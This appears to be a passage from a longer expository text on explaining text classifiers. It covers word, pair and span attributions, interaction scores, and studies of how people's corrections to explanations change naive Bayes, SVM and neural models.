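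All five methods became less accurate as the formulas had more features, more interactions, or interactions among more features. SHAP was the most accurate. Carmichael and Scheirer measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation's contributions are in the right proportions and 1 if they are unrelated to the right ones. On the tabular datasets, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, and LIME's was between 0.06 and 0.95 depending on the dataset and model. On the digits, the errors were 0.05 for SHAP and 0.25 for LIME.

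SHAP's good result is weak evidence that people would read its scores correctly, because the benchmark checks only the total score of features that interact. When part of the formula combines several features, the program adds up their scores and compares the total with that part's true contribution. For "not good", the Shapley values 0 and −2 add up to the correct −2, so SHAP would pass on the same example that leads to a harmful correction. Scores of +50 and −52 would also pass, because they have the same total.

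Carmichael and Scheirer expect explanation methods to do worse on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions than the models in their tests. Some direct evidence for text comes from an LSTM sentiment classifier, a type of model that predates BERT and reads a sentence one word at a time. In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) found at least one interaction in more than 95% of the test sentences they considered for a study with people. They used an automatic detector and warn that it may not find the correct interactions. Unlike iBreakDown, they did not require an interaction to outweigh the separate effects, so the figure isn't comparable with the 36%.

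### Scoring pairs and phrases

The most direct remedy is to report the interaction as a separate score. The explanation of "not good" then has three entries: +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −4 for the pair. They still add up to −2, and a reader can now correctly work out the effect of deleting either word. The two models that had identical explanations now have different ones, since the model in which "not" is negative by itself gets 0 for "good", −2 for "not" and 0 for the pair.

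Scoring words in groups produces many more entries than scoring them one at a time. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, and a post of 200 words has 19,900. Pairs may not be enough, because "not very good" involves three words, and a sentence of 20 words has 1,140 triples. Someone has to decide which scores to calculate and which to show.

Interaction scores can also be misread. The −4 is the difference between the phrase's effect, which is −2, and the sum of its words' effects. Suppose a model outputs −2 for "bad", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not bad". The interaction is +1, but the model's output for "not bad" is still negative. A reader who sees a green +1 beside the phrase could easily think the output is positive.

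A simpler option is to keep the list of single words and add error bars. Gosiewska and Biecek calculate each word's contribution for many random orders of the words and draw the spread as a bar. "Good" would have a score of 0 with a bar from −2 to +2, while a word that the model ignores would have a score of 0 with no spread. Readers can tell from the wide bar that the effect of "good" depends on another word, but not which one.

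Tsang and colleagues search for the important interactions and present them in levels. Their program, Mahé, collects the model's outputs on altered copies of a sentence, as LIME does, but then trains a small neural network on them and uses its weights to identify which words the network combines. The first level of the explanation is an ordinary list of word scores. Each further level adds an interaction fitted to the error left by the earlier levels, so the single-word scores stay the same.

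For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", word scores alone explained 62% of the variance in the LSTM's outputs on the altered copies. Adding the interaction between "not" and "bad" raised this to 75%, and a further interaction among "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 92%. Across the sentences in which Mahé detected interactions, the average squared error was 0.101 with word scores alone, 0.056 with one interaction added and 0.024 with all the detected interactions.

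The extra levels exposed at least one apparent bug. The LSTM treated the combinations "too … bad" and "only … worse" as positive wherever they occurred. A list of single-word scores would have no entry for these combinations. Tsang and colleagues largely corrected the fault by retraining the model, which is possible only if feedback can be given on an interaction.

They also asked 60 crowd workers to compare explanations with and without an interaction. For "The movie makes absolutely no sense", for example, one explanation scored "absolutely" and "no" separately and the other scored them together. The majority preferred the version with an interaction for 65% of the 40 sentences. The preference was modest, and the workers did not have to predict or correct anything, so it doesn't show that they understood the model better.

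### Comparing words, pairs and spans

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) ran a broader test on BERT-type models in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They compared scores for single words, pairs of words, and pairs of longer phrases, or spans. They had BERT and a similar model, BART, decide whether one statement follows from another and check a claim against evidence. Two models, two tasks and three ways of calculating the scores gave 12 comparisons for each property they measured.

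When the test was to delete the highest-scoring parts of the text and see whether the prediction changed, single words came first in 7 of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other 5. When the test was to keep only the highest-scoring parts and see whether the prediction stayed the same, spans came first 7 times and single words 3 times. Spans keep phrases intact, but they often include words that are unnecessary for the prediction, which dilutes the effect of deleting a span.

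Sun and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first one's answers, and spans helped it most in 9 of the 12 comparisons, by as much as 7.9 points of F-score. Word pairs and spans agreed better than single-word scores with the words that human annotators had marked, and single-word scores often agreed less well than a random selection. Word pairs had the most evenly spread scores, which makes it harder for a reader to pick out the few that matter.

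These results don't settle the question of negation. Every pair in the study links a word or span in one text to a word or span in the other, such as "riots" in a claim and "riots" in the evidence, so a pair within a single sentence, such as "not good", never gets a score. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also converted the pairs back into plain sets of words before deleting or keeping them. The tests therefore measure whether an explanation picks out the right words, and would give the same result if the interaction scores had the wrong sign.

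Whether interactions are worth showing also depends on the task. Sun reports later work that used the three kinds of scores to guide a model that writes explanations in ordinary language. Pairs and spans made these explanations more faithful than single words did when the task was to compare two statements, but single words worked best for picking the more sensible of two statements. In a related fact-checking system, explanations that stayed close to the extracted spans were more faithful, but people found a looser version more helpful, perhaps because isolated fragments leave out context that readers want.

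### Letting the reader choose the groups

Another remedy is to let people group the words themselves, since they often know which ones belong together. In *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the user divides a text into groups of words and the program calculates a Shapley value for each group. A user who puts "not" and "good" in one group gets a single score of −2 for the phrase. Grouping also makes long texts manageable, since 200 words might become 15 groups.

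In their worked example, the language model GPT-4o-mini has to say whether a restaurant suits a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer loves steak but won't eat raw meat. The model correctly advises against it. With one score per sentence, the user can see that the two relevant sentences matter but not which facts in them the model used. After the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", the scores show that the model relied on the right facts. The tool checks the scores by removing or adding the top-scoring groups and tracking how fast the answer changes. On this measure, the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

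Ten people, none of whom had used attributions before, made explanations with the tool. Four machine-learning practitioners then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods and chose the human-made one 64% of the time. The six creators with machine-learning experience rated the tool 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use, while the four novices rated it 3.0. Both groups said it helped them understand the model. These figures are rough because so few people took part. The judges also chose the explanation they found most helpful without having to act on it.

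Choosing groups requires the user to guess which words act together before seeing any evidence. Someone who suspects that "not" is the problem will probably leave it in a group of its own and get the same misleading −2 as before. Boyle and colleagues include the fidelity check partly to guard against this confirmation bias. The groups can also interact with each other, and the tool does not score these interactions. Groups cannot overlap, so a user who wants scores for both "good" and "not good" has to run the explanation twice.

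### When the model's own weights mislead

Even a simple model's own weights can mislead when its features overlap. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) examines a logistic regression whose features are patterns instead of single words. One pattern is the word "nothing" followed within a few words by any positive word. The paper's example sentence, "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", matches four patterns.

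| Pattern | Matching words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive word | "better" | +1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | "nothing" | −0.4 |
| "nothing" and then a positive word | "nothing … better" | −0.9 |

With a constant of −0.1, the total is +0.3, which gives a 57% probability that the sentence is positive. The list shows the exact weights the model uses, but a reader who looks at the top entry will conclude that the model called the sentence positive because of "better". The two patterns with "nothing" more than cancel "better", and "hot sausages" makes the total positive. The list also draws attention away from a fault in the model, which counts "nothing better than" as slightly negative even though it is high praise.

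The AXPLR method treats each pattern as an argument for or against the prediction. Overlapping patterns support each other if they favor the same label and attack each other if they don't. In one version, general patterns pass their strength to the more specific patterns that contain them. "Nothing … better" starts with a strength of 0.9 against the sentence being positive, gains 0.4 from "nothing" and loses 1.2 to "better", which leaves 0.1 against. The explanation then lists "hot sausages" at +0.5 and "nothing … better" at −0.1, and the reader can open the second entry to see what went into it. The total doesn't change because the method only regroups the model's weights.

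To see whether the regrouped scores made more sense to people, the researchers had crowd workers rate phrases from 500 clothing reviews as positive or negative. The ratings correlated at 0.53 with the ordinary weights, 0.63 with the scores from this version of AXPLR, and 0.69 with the scores from another version, where specific patterns pass their strength to general ones. This shows that the regrouped scores are more plausible, but not that they are more useful for debugging.

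AXPLR also had no clear effect in a practical task. A hundred people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of one of four explanations. Those who saw the ordinary pattern weights averaged 6.56 correct answers out of 10, as did those who saw the simpler form of AXPLR. Those who saw the form with expandable entries averaged 6.76, but the differences were not significant.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that the method could matter more for debugging. They warn that people who see the weight of one pattern without seeing the related patterns may misunderstand the model and give feedback that harms its performance. They did not test this. The people in their experiments judged phrases and reviews but never corrected the model.

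## What people say when asked to correct an explanation

A person who sees a wrong prediction can simply supply the right label. Someone who also sees an explanation can say more. On the forum, the corrections could take these forms:

| Correction | Example | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "This post is about cooking" | What this post is about |
| Irrelevant word | "Ignore 'Marlowe'" | That the word is a bad clue in other posts too |
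| Missing word | "Use 'sourdough'" | A good clue that the explanation doesn't show |
| New weight | "Count 'starter' half as much" | How large the weight should be, given all the others |
| Combination | "'Starter' near 'seed' means gardening" | How the words change each other's meaning |
| Rule | "File a reply with the post it answers" | When the rule holds, and whether the model can apply it |

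A label describes one post, but the other corrections are general claims that also apply to posts the person hasn't read. A developer who deletes "Marlowe" after seeing one post about bread changes the prediction for every post with that signature. Anyone can say that a signature is irrelevant, but some corrections require knowledge of the model. The right weight for "starter", for example, depends on the weights of the words that usually appear with it.

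### What people suggest unprompted

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues let 13 students without a background in computer science make any suggestion they liked. The students worked with 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders: personal messages, résumés, bankruptcy and company news. Each student read 40 correctly filed emails for practice, then thought aloud and wrote on printouts while reviewing the classifier's choices for other emails.

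Participants spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation. The first showed the rule that put the message in its folder. The second listed up to five words that counted most towards the folder and up to five that counted most against it. The third showed a similar message from the training data and highlighted important words that both messages shared. The rules came from a rule-learning program called Ripper, and the other two kinds of explanation came from a naive Bayes classifier.

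The participants produced 331 criticisms and suggestions:

| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| Add or remove words | 53% |
| Change a word's weight or importance | 12% |
| Extract clues differently, such as by recognizing web addresses | 10% |
| Combine words, such as a first and a last name | 5% |
| Use relationships, such as which message this one answers | 4% |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% |

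The explanation people saw influenced what they tried to correct. The word lists prompted 69% of the suggestions about weights, and the similar messages prompted 63% of the suggestions about combinations. Stumpf and colleagues judged that methods available in 2007 could handle about half of the suggestions, though many of those would require the program to have some common-sense knowledge about topics. The rest would have needed new research.

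People were fairly good at spotting mistakes. They disagreed with the classifier on 28% of the messages. Judging by the employee's filing, they were right on 22% of all messages and wrong on 6%. On a further 22%, participants agreed with the classifier but not with the employee, who may have known something they didn't or may have misfiled the message. These figures cover only the labels. Nobody applied the 331 suggestions to the classifiers, so the study doesn't show how many would have helped.

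Some of the complaints were about the explanation rather than the classifier. One participant objected that "points" was the only word highlighted as common to two messages. The classifier had used all the words in the message, but the display showed only the shared words with the highest weights. A developer who changed the classifier in response would be trying to fix a fault it didn't have. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that a system for collecting feedback needs some way to distinguish the two kinds of complaint.

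Several people also couldn't understand the display's statement that the classifier would be more certain without the words that counted against a folder. Nobody said anything good about the list of these words. Leaving it out would make the explanation easier to read, but people would then see only the evidence for each prediction.

### Reacting to the scores on display

People react differently when they see a number for every feature. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, combined explanations with active learning. The task was to judge from census data, such as age, occupation and marital status, whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The data were tabular, so the results may not carry over fully to text.

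The 36 crowd workers were in three groups of 12. One group supplied labels without seeing the model's predictions. Another saw each prediction and said whether it was right. The last group also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution, rated the explanation and could comment on it. Everyone taught an early version of the model and a more mature one, using 20 cases for each, and the program retrained the model after every answer.

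The explanations made no significant difference to how much the models learned. The early model gained 13.7 percentage points of accuracy from the group that saw no predictions, 11.7 from the group that saw predictions and 11.8 from the group that also saw explanations. The mature model hardly changed in any group. The explanations didn't lead to more useful labels, but the program used only the labels, not the ratings or comments, so the study didn't test whether corrections to the explanations would have helped.

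The effect of explanations on the labels depended on how well people knew the task. Among those who had done well in a practice round, people who saw explanations labeled more accurately than people who saw only predictions. Among those who had done badly, explanations made the labels less accurate, because people more often agreed with the model when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring. The evidence is weak, with 12 people in each group and a p-value of 0.05 for the mistaken agreement, but it suggests a risk in asking people for corrections on a subject they don't know, since a reasonable-looking explanation may lead them to drop a correct objection.

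There were 81 comments about adjusting a weight, 28 about removing, reversing or adding a feature, 12 about the ranking of features and 10 about combinations of features, such as working hours mattering less in farming and fishing. In the Enron study, by contrast, suggestions to add or remove words far outnumbered those about weights. One likely reason for the difference is that people can easily suggest making a bar in a chart longer or shorter. Another is that they can easily think of words related to résumés but would struggle to think of new columns for a census table.

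Although the chart showed many features, the typical comment mentioned only one, often one that surprised the person, such as a positive score for being divorced. Only one participant asked for a feature that the chart didn't show. People who saw predictions without explanations mostly talked about occupation, so the chart did get people to consider features they might otherwise have ignored. But a person who addresses only the most surprising bar may leave a larger, less noticeable fault uncorrected.

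People were vague about how much a feature's weight should change, writing, for example, that marital status should count "somewhat less". Some returned to the same feature across several cases, trying to bring its weight into the range they had in mind. Ghai and colleagues think people without training will struggle to give an accurate number, and suggest showing them the effect of a rough correction immediately so they can adjust it. They also warn against applying such feedback exactly as people give it.

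Six comments expressed confusion about how the scores led to the prediction. One person complained that all the information pointed to a high income, apparently without accounting for the negative starting value. Misreading an additive explanation this way could lead someone to shrink bars that were correct.

Other objections may have been about fairness rather than accuracy. Someone who asked why being female lowered the score may have thought the model should not use sex. That person might want the feature removed even if the model might then predict census incomes slightly less accurately. A developer has to know whether an objection is about accuracy or fairness before judging the correction by its effect on accuracy.

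### Corrections with and without an explanation

In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested whether people give better corrections when they can see an explanation. They ran two experiments, each with 180 crowd workers, using a naive Bayes classifier that sorts newsgroup emails into hockey and baseball. The classifier was trained on 16 emails in the first experiment and was 76.5% accurate, while in the second it was trained on 200 and was 94.4% accurate.

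Each person reviewed 20 emails. Half of the people saw three highlighted words in each email, and the other half saw no explanation. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three most useful words and the sport those words indicated.

After the experiment, the researchers applied the feedback either by adding the labeled emails to the training data or by raising the weight of each named word by 20% for the chosen sport and lowering it by 20% for the other. People therefore only had to give a word and a direction, which the income study suggests they can do, and the program set the size of the change.

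| Classifier | Accuracy before | After labels | After words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 16 emails | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Trained on 200 emails | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Both kinds of feedback helped, especially with the weaker classifier. Showing people the highlighted words changed the accuracy of the updated classifiers by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it did influence which words people chose. With the weaker classifier, 28% of the words named by people who saw highlights matched the classifier's top words, compared with 21% for people who saw none. With the stronger classifier, the figures were 52% and 40%.

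This comparison is useful because only the explanation varied. The program highlighted words that were much more common in one sport than in the other, regardless of which sport was predicted, so the highlights could mislead by including words that counted against the prediction. Even so, people who saw the highlights gave feedback that was just as good.

But the task was an easy test. Nearly everyone could tell hockey from baseball, with only 1% of their own labels wrong, and could think of good words without help. They also named words that the classifier should use, and never had to decide whether a word it already used was a mistake. A misleading score seems most likely to do damage when people make that decision.

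### Frustration, trust and imagined progress

The same experiments measured how people felt about the classifier. With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, probably because the highlighted words were often poor. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. People who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback had the worst experience. However, the interaction between the two factors was not significant, so the experiments didn't show that explanations were more frustrating for people who couldn't give feedback than for those who could.

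With the stronger classifier, neither seeing explanations nor giving feedback had a significant effect on frustration. But people who had to name useful words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and feedback together.

Many people also believed the classifier was learning when it wasn't. In the first experiment, 76% of those who named words expected it to do better on new emails, as did 59% of those who gave labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. Over half of those who gave no feedback predicted it would now correctly label an email it had got wrong earlier. Seeing an explanation made no significant difference to these expectations.

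*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) reports three experiments on how giving feedback affects people's opinion of a system. None of the systems used the feedback. This kept the system the same for everyone, but it means the results concern people's impressions and not the quality of their corrections.

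The first experiment extended a 2020 study in which people checked a program that drew boxes around faces in photographs. People who corrected the boxes in that study trusted the program less and underestimated its accuracy. The 2026 paper's summary repeats this conclusion, but the results of its extended experiment, with 107 people, are weaker. Correcting the boxes had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, compared with just saying whether each answer was right. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes were more inclined to think the program had got worse over time. The experiment is also not an independent check on the 2020 study, because two of its four groups came from that study.

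The other two experiments used a naive Bayes classifier for passages from computer science and history textbooks, with 144 crowd workers in one and 94 students in the other. Everyone reviewed 45 passages. The type of feedback people gave (none, correcting the subject, or also editing the list of top words) made no significant difference to their trust, their estimates of accuracy or how relevant they found the words.

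Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a face box feels like fixing somebody's mistake, while choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion and feels more like shaping the system. They may be right, but the image and text tasks differed in other ways, and no experiment varied only subjectivity.

In the text experiments, the researchers planted a bug by reversing the classifier's values for "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that they counted towards history instead of computer science. Anyone editing the word lists could remove these words. The paper reports people's ratings but not how often they removed the three words, so it doesn't show whether people noticed the bug or whether their edits would have fixed it.

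In both text experiments, people in all groups estimated on average that the classifier was more accurate in the last round than in the first, although it was 80% accurate throughout. Given this result and the expectations that Smith-Renner and colleagues recorded, a person's sense that the corrections are working is poor evidence that they are. People who see no meaningful change after giving feedback can also end up more frustrated than if they had never had the option, according to Honeycutt and colleagues, who cite a 2008 experiment by Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*.

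### Correct scores that look wrong

People may also object to an accurate score. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regressions to tell five-star Amazon reviews from one-star reviews. "Problems" indicated a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" indicated a negative review of a car product, because customers seldom mention the fit unless it is bad. "Minutes" indicated a positive review for car products and a negative one for pet products, because customers wrote that they installed the car products in minutes and that the pet products broke in minutes.

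These weights are faithful explanations. For the main part of the study, Qu and colleagues chose only words whose removal significantly lowered a classifier's performance. Telling a classifier to ignore "problems" would therefore make it worse, even though the attribution is right and the request sounds sensible.

Three hundred crowd workers each judged four such words. For each word, they said whether it suggested a positive or negative review, gave examples of how reviewers might use it, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Workers given no further information got the sentiment right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In only 25% of cases, they got the sentiment right and also said the system should treat the word as strong evidence.

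These people judged each word without first seeing the classifier's verdict on it, so they were not correcting an explanation. The researchers had also picked words they expected to seem odd. For both reasons, the 25% is not an estimate of how often people would give good corrections in practice. It does show how little intuition helps with words of this kind. A later section describes how prior beliefs about a word can even outweigh feedback about a model's performance.

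People can also make the opposite mistake. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted words in reviews at random, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

Qu and colleagues tested three kinds of extra information to help people judge the odd words. The first was a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. The second was 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contained it. The third was a short list of common phrases for each sentiment, such as "no more problems" and "problems with". Three groups of 50 people each got a different kind of information, and a fourth group of 50 got none. Two more groups got the chart plus either the reviews or the phrases.

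The chart alone improved people's answers about the word's sentiment and about whether to rely on it, but it didn't help them explain why the word was a good clue. They also didn't find the chart more helpful or trustworthy than having no information. The phrases alone improved their answers about sentiment and their explanations, but didn't clearly improve their decisions about whether to rely on the word. Only the chart and the phrases together improved all three.

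A developer wouldn't have to prepare this information for every word. Qu and colleagues had the language model BART estimate how positive each of 600 words would seem to a reader, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgments. A program could compare such estimates with the classifier's weights and add phrases only where the two disagree.

The pie chart could also mislead, because it would make a spurious correlation look just as justified as a real one. Almost all of Marlowe's posts in the training data are about gardening, so a chart for the name would look like strong evidence for keeping it. The developer would learn more from reading the posts, where they could see that "No more problems" is a reason for the label and a signature under a post about compost is not.

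## Applying corrections to words and their weights

When the forum developer says "ignore 'Marlowe'", a program has to change the classifier to follow that instruction. This is simplest when the classifier stores one weight for each word, because the program can change that word's weight directly. Neural networks don't have a single weight for each word, so developers often retrain them with a penalty on their attributions, a method the next section covers.

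### What one weight does

Naive Bayes, the classifier in several of the studies so far, learns by counting. For each label c, it estimates how common each word w is in texts with that label:

P(w | c) = (p + count of w in texts labeled c) ÷ (the same sum over all words)

The number p is usually 1. It works like an imaginary extra occurrence of the word, and keeps the estimate above zero for words that never occur with the label. To classify a post, the program multiplies the estimates for all its words. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

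log [P(gardening | post) ÷ P(cooking | post)] = log [P(gardening) ÷ P(cooking)] + Σ f(w) × log [P(w | gardening) ÷ P(w | cooking)]

The left side is the log-odds, which is positive if gardening is the more likely label. The first term on the right depends on how many training posts have each label. In the sum, f(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the post, and the logarithm beside it is the word's weight.

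Suppose the forum's classifier works this way. It has 500 training posts for each topic, so the first term is 0. If the two sets of posts are also equally long, the weights for the post about bread might be as follows, with every other word at 0.

| Word | Count in gardening posts | Count in cooking posts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marlowe" | 120 | 1 | log (121 ÷ 2) = +4.10 |
| "starter" | 4 | 30 | log (5 ÷ 31) = −1.82 |
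| "doubled" | 1 | 7 | log (2 ÷ 8) = −1.39 |

The log-odds of gardening are 0.89, a probability of 71%. Halving the weight of "Marlowe" to 2.05 lowers the log-odds to −1.16 and the probability to 24%. Setting the weight to 0 lowers the probability to 4%.

The second change also lowers the gardening probability of a post from Marlowe that says only "See you all on Saturday" from 98% to 50%. A naive Bayes classifier adds the weights together, so the developer can work out exactly what a correction will do. Hidden interactions therefore can't be the reason a correction makes this kind of classifier worse.

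Ignoring one word can still fail to fix the model when other words give the same clue. If Marlowe's signature included the motto "Dig for joy", those words would have high weights too, and ignoring the name would leave them in place.

### Dragging the bars in EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues let users change word weights in EluciDebug, a prototype email program that sorts messages with naive Bayes. It shows the words used in each prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence, and a chart with a bar for each word in each folder. Dragging a bar upward raises p for that word in that folder, as if the word had occurred there more often. On the forum, raising p for "Marlowe" in cooking from 1 to 60 would cut its weight from 4.10 to about 0.68. EluciDebug adjusts p as new labeled messages arrive, since otherwise the growing counts would outweigh the correction.

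Under the design's principles, an explanation should be sound, meaning it doesn't describe the model as simpler than it is, and complete, meaning it doesn't leave out important information the model uses. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree is unsound, and showing ten of a model's 10,000 words is incomplete. An additive explanation is also unsound if the model relies on interactions. But a full account of a complicated model would overwhelm people, so Kulesza and colleagues simplified the model rather than the explanation. EluciDebug starts with only ten words, all visible to the user.

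Other principles are that people should be able to make corrections directly on the explanation, see what each one changes, and reverse any that do harm. EluciDebug therefore has unlimited undo and marks the predictions that have just changed. But undo only helps people who notice the damage, and the studies in the previous section suggest that many would not.

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. The participants had 30 minutes to teach it to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with ten labeled messages and 1,185 unlabeled ones. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations and could only label messages.

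| Average result | Full program | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| F-score with the selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F-score with every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program added 34.5 words on average and removed 7.4 of the original ten, which the program had chosen based on ten messages. Each of their actions improved the F-score about twice as much as an action by people who only labeled messages. But when the researchers let the classifiers use every word, the label-only group's classifiers did better. That analysis ignored the word corrections and compared classifiers trained on 182 labels with classifiers trained on 47, so it mainly shows that labeling many messages works well when labeling is quick.

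The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the word corrections, because one group had both and the other had neither. Smith-Renner and colleagues varied the two separately, on the same two sports, and found that seeing an explanation made almost no difference to the value of people's feedback.

### Deleting words and retraining

Deleting a word has a less predictable effect when an algorithm fits all the weights together, because the weights of other words can change to compensate. Ribeiro and colleagues tried deleting words from the atheism classifier that relied on "Posting" and other words from message headers. It was a support vector machine, which places a boundary between two labels as far as possible from the nearest training texts on either side. Their version could take combinations of words into account, so LIME's explanations, which add up a separate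 contribution from each word, could only approximate it.

Ten crowd workers each looked at ten posts, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's words from the training data and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. They showed each of these to five more people, which gave 50 classifiers, and each of those to another five, which gave 250. Repeating the process matters because a classifier can use names as clues in place of headers, and the names show up in the explanations only after the headers are gone.

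The researchers tested the classifiers on their 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity, which the workers didn't know about. The deletions raised the average accuracy above the original classifier's 57.3%, and the classifiers' accuracy varied less with each round. The paper shows the accuracy after each round only in a graph. The gains were larger when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random, and people removed more words (an average of 200 over the three rounds, against 157). They largely agreed on which words to remove, with at least half of them choosing 174 of the 200. All three rounds took just under 11 minutes.

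The word-level explanations worked here even though they could not describe the model exactly. The inaccuracy probably mattered little because the correction was so simple. A worker who recognizes "Posting" as part of a header can reject it without knowing how large its effect is or which other words that effect depends on. But everyone in the experiment saw LIME explanations, so a plain list of common words in the training posts might have worked as well.

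The choice of test data also mattered, because the headers were still useful clues on held-out newsgroup posts. Someone who tested the workers' deletions only on those posts might have concluded that the deletions were harmful.

### Labeling words when documents are scarce

A person can also tell a classifier which words matter before it has learned much, for instance that "puck" indicates hockey. Researchers call this feature labeling. It should help most when there are few labeled documents, because a word that occurs in only three of them may be there by chance.

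In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones first measured how much perfect advice about which words to use would help. For each of 42 tasks, a program with access to all the correct labels chose the most informative words, and the researchers trained a support vector machine on those words alone. On the 20 Newsgroups topics, this raised the average F-score from 0.07 to 0.22 with seven labeled documents, and from 0.21 to 0.29 with 22. With 1,000 labeled documents and no advice, the score was 0.45.

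Eight people then judged words for five of the tasks. Each person saw one word at a time, either from the 20 most informative or from much further down the list. People recognized 65% of the informative words, and 58% of the words they called relevant were on the ideal list. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 documents were 38% and 35%. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds on average, while labeling a document took 14.3 seconds.

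Some good clues are hard to recognize without knowing the subject. *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006) gives the example of "ct", which is a strong sign that a news article is about company earnings. People who don't realize that it stands for "cents" may call it irrelevant.

Raghavan and colleagues applied the advice by multiplying the counts of the words marked as relevant by ten. Training a support vector machine keeps its weights as small as possible, and a word with counts ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. When several solutions fit the documents, the algorithm therefore relies more on the marked words. The table shows the F-scores.

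| Task | 7 documents, labels only | 7 documents, words too | 22 documents, labels only | 22 documents, words too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Advice about words helped every time, most of all for Hurricane Mitch, where the classifier had learned almost nothing from the documents. However, a program simulated the user in this test, answering from lists of words that people had already judged relevant, so no person had to keep giving good answers while watching the classifier change.

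Naive Bayes can use the same kind of advice through p. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a system that learns from labels on both words and documents, fast enough for interactive use. In the version that other researchers have tested, a word that someone has labeled as a sign of hockey is counted as if it had appeared more often in hockey texts than it did.

### Ideal advice and real advice

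Many studies of feature labeling use a program to choose the words, which can make the method look better than it is. In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) asked 43 people without a background in machine learning to choose them instead. Each person had 12 minutes to highlight anything in 24 labeled newsgroup messages that might help a program label future messages. The messages were about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. The participants saw no explanations, so no attribution could have misled them.

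People chose about 32 clues each. The researchers scored these by information gain, which is how much knowing whether a text contains a clue reduces uncertainty about the text's topic. The clues averaged 0.035, compared with 0.078 for words that a program picked using the whole collection. Ten people chose "sale", the program's top word, but nobody chose "writes", its top word for medicine.

"Writes" probably comes from the line that introduces a quoted reply, as in "Jane Smith writes:". If so, it reflects the habits of one newsgroup and would do little to help recognize medical texts from elsewhere. The people who ignored it lost points on this measure but may have given better advice for out-of-distribution data.

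The classifier could not previously use about 40% of the clues. Phrases such as "space shuttle" did well, with an average information gain of 0.048. Combinations of separate words, such as "cold" with "flu", averaged only 0.011, presumably because few messages contain both. People can therefore suggest words that act together, but such suggestions may affect very few predictions.

*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) used the same people's advice to compare algorithms. With ten ideal words per topic, the F-score of naive Bayes on these messages rose from 0.64 to 0.82. Real advice produced smaller gains, and for some algorithms the score was about 10% lower than with ideal advice. Still, every algorithm that learned only from the labeled messages and the advice did better on average than it did without the advice, and naive Bayes with extra imaginary word occurrences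 did best.

Locally weighted logistic regression also coped well with poor advice. It fits a new model for each text it has to classify and gives more influence to similar training texts. The advice changes which texts count as similar. If a new message contains words that someone has labeled as signs of medicine, the medical training messages have more influence. The method may tolerate bad suggestions because they change how much influence each training message has but don't directly set the weight of any word.

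The support vector machine gained less. Besides scaling up the marked words, this version added artificial documents that each contained a single labeled word. Its results depended heavily on how much influence those documents had, which is difficult to tune with only 24 messages. Wong and colleagues found that some people's advice lowered the scores on test messages, and lowered them more for the support vector machine than for locally weighted regression. These people gave their advice without seeing any explanation of the model.

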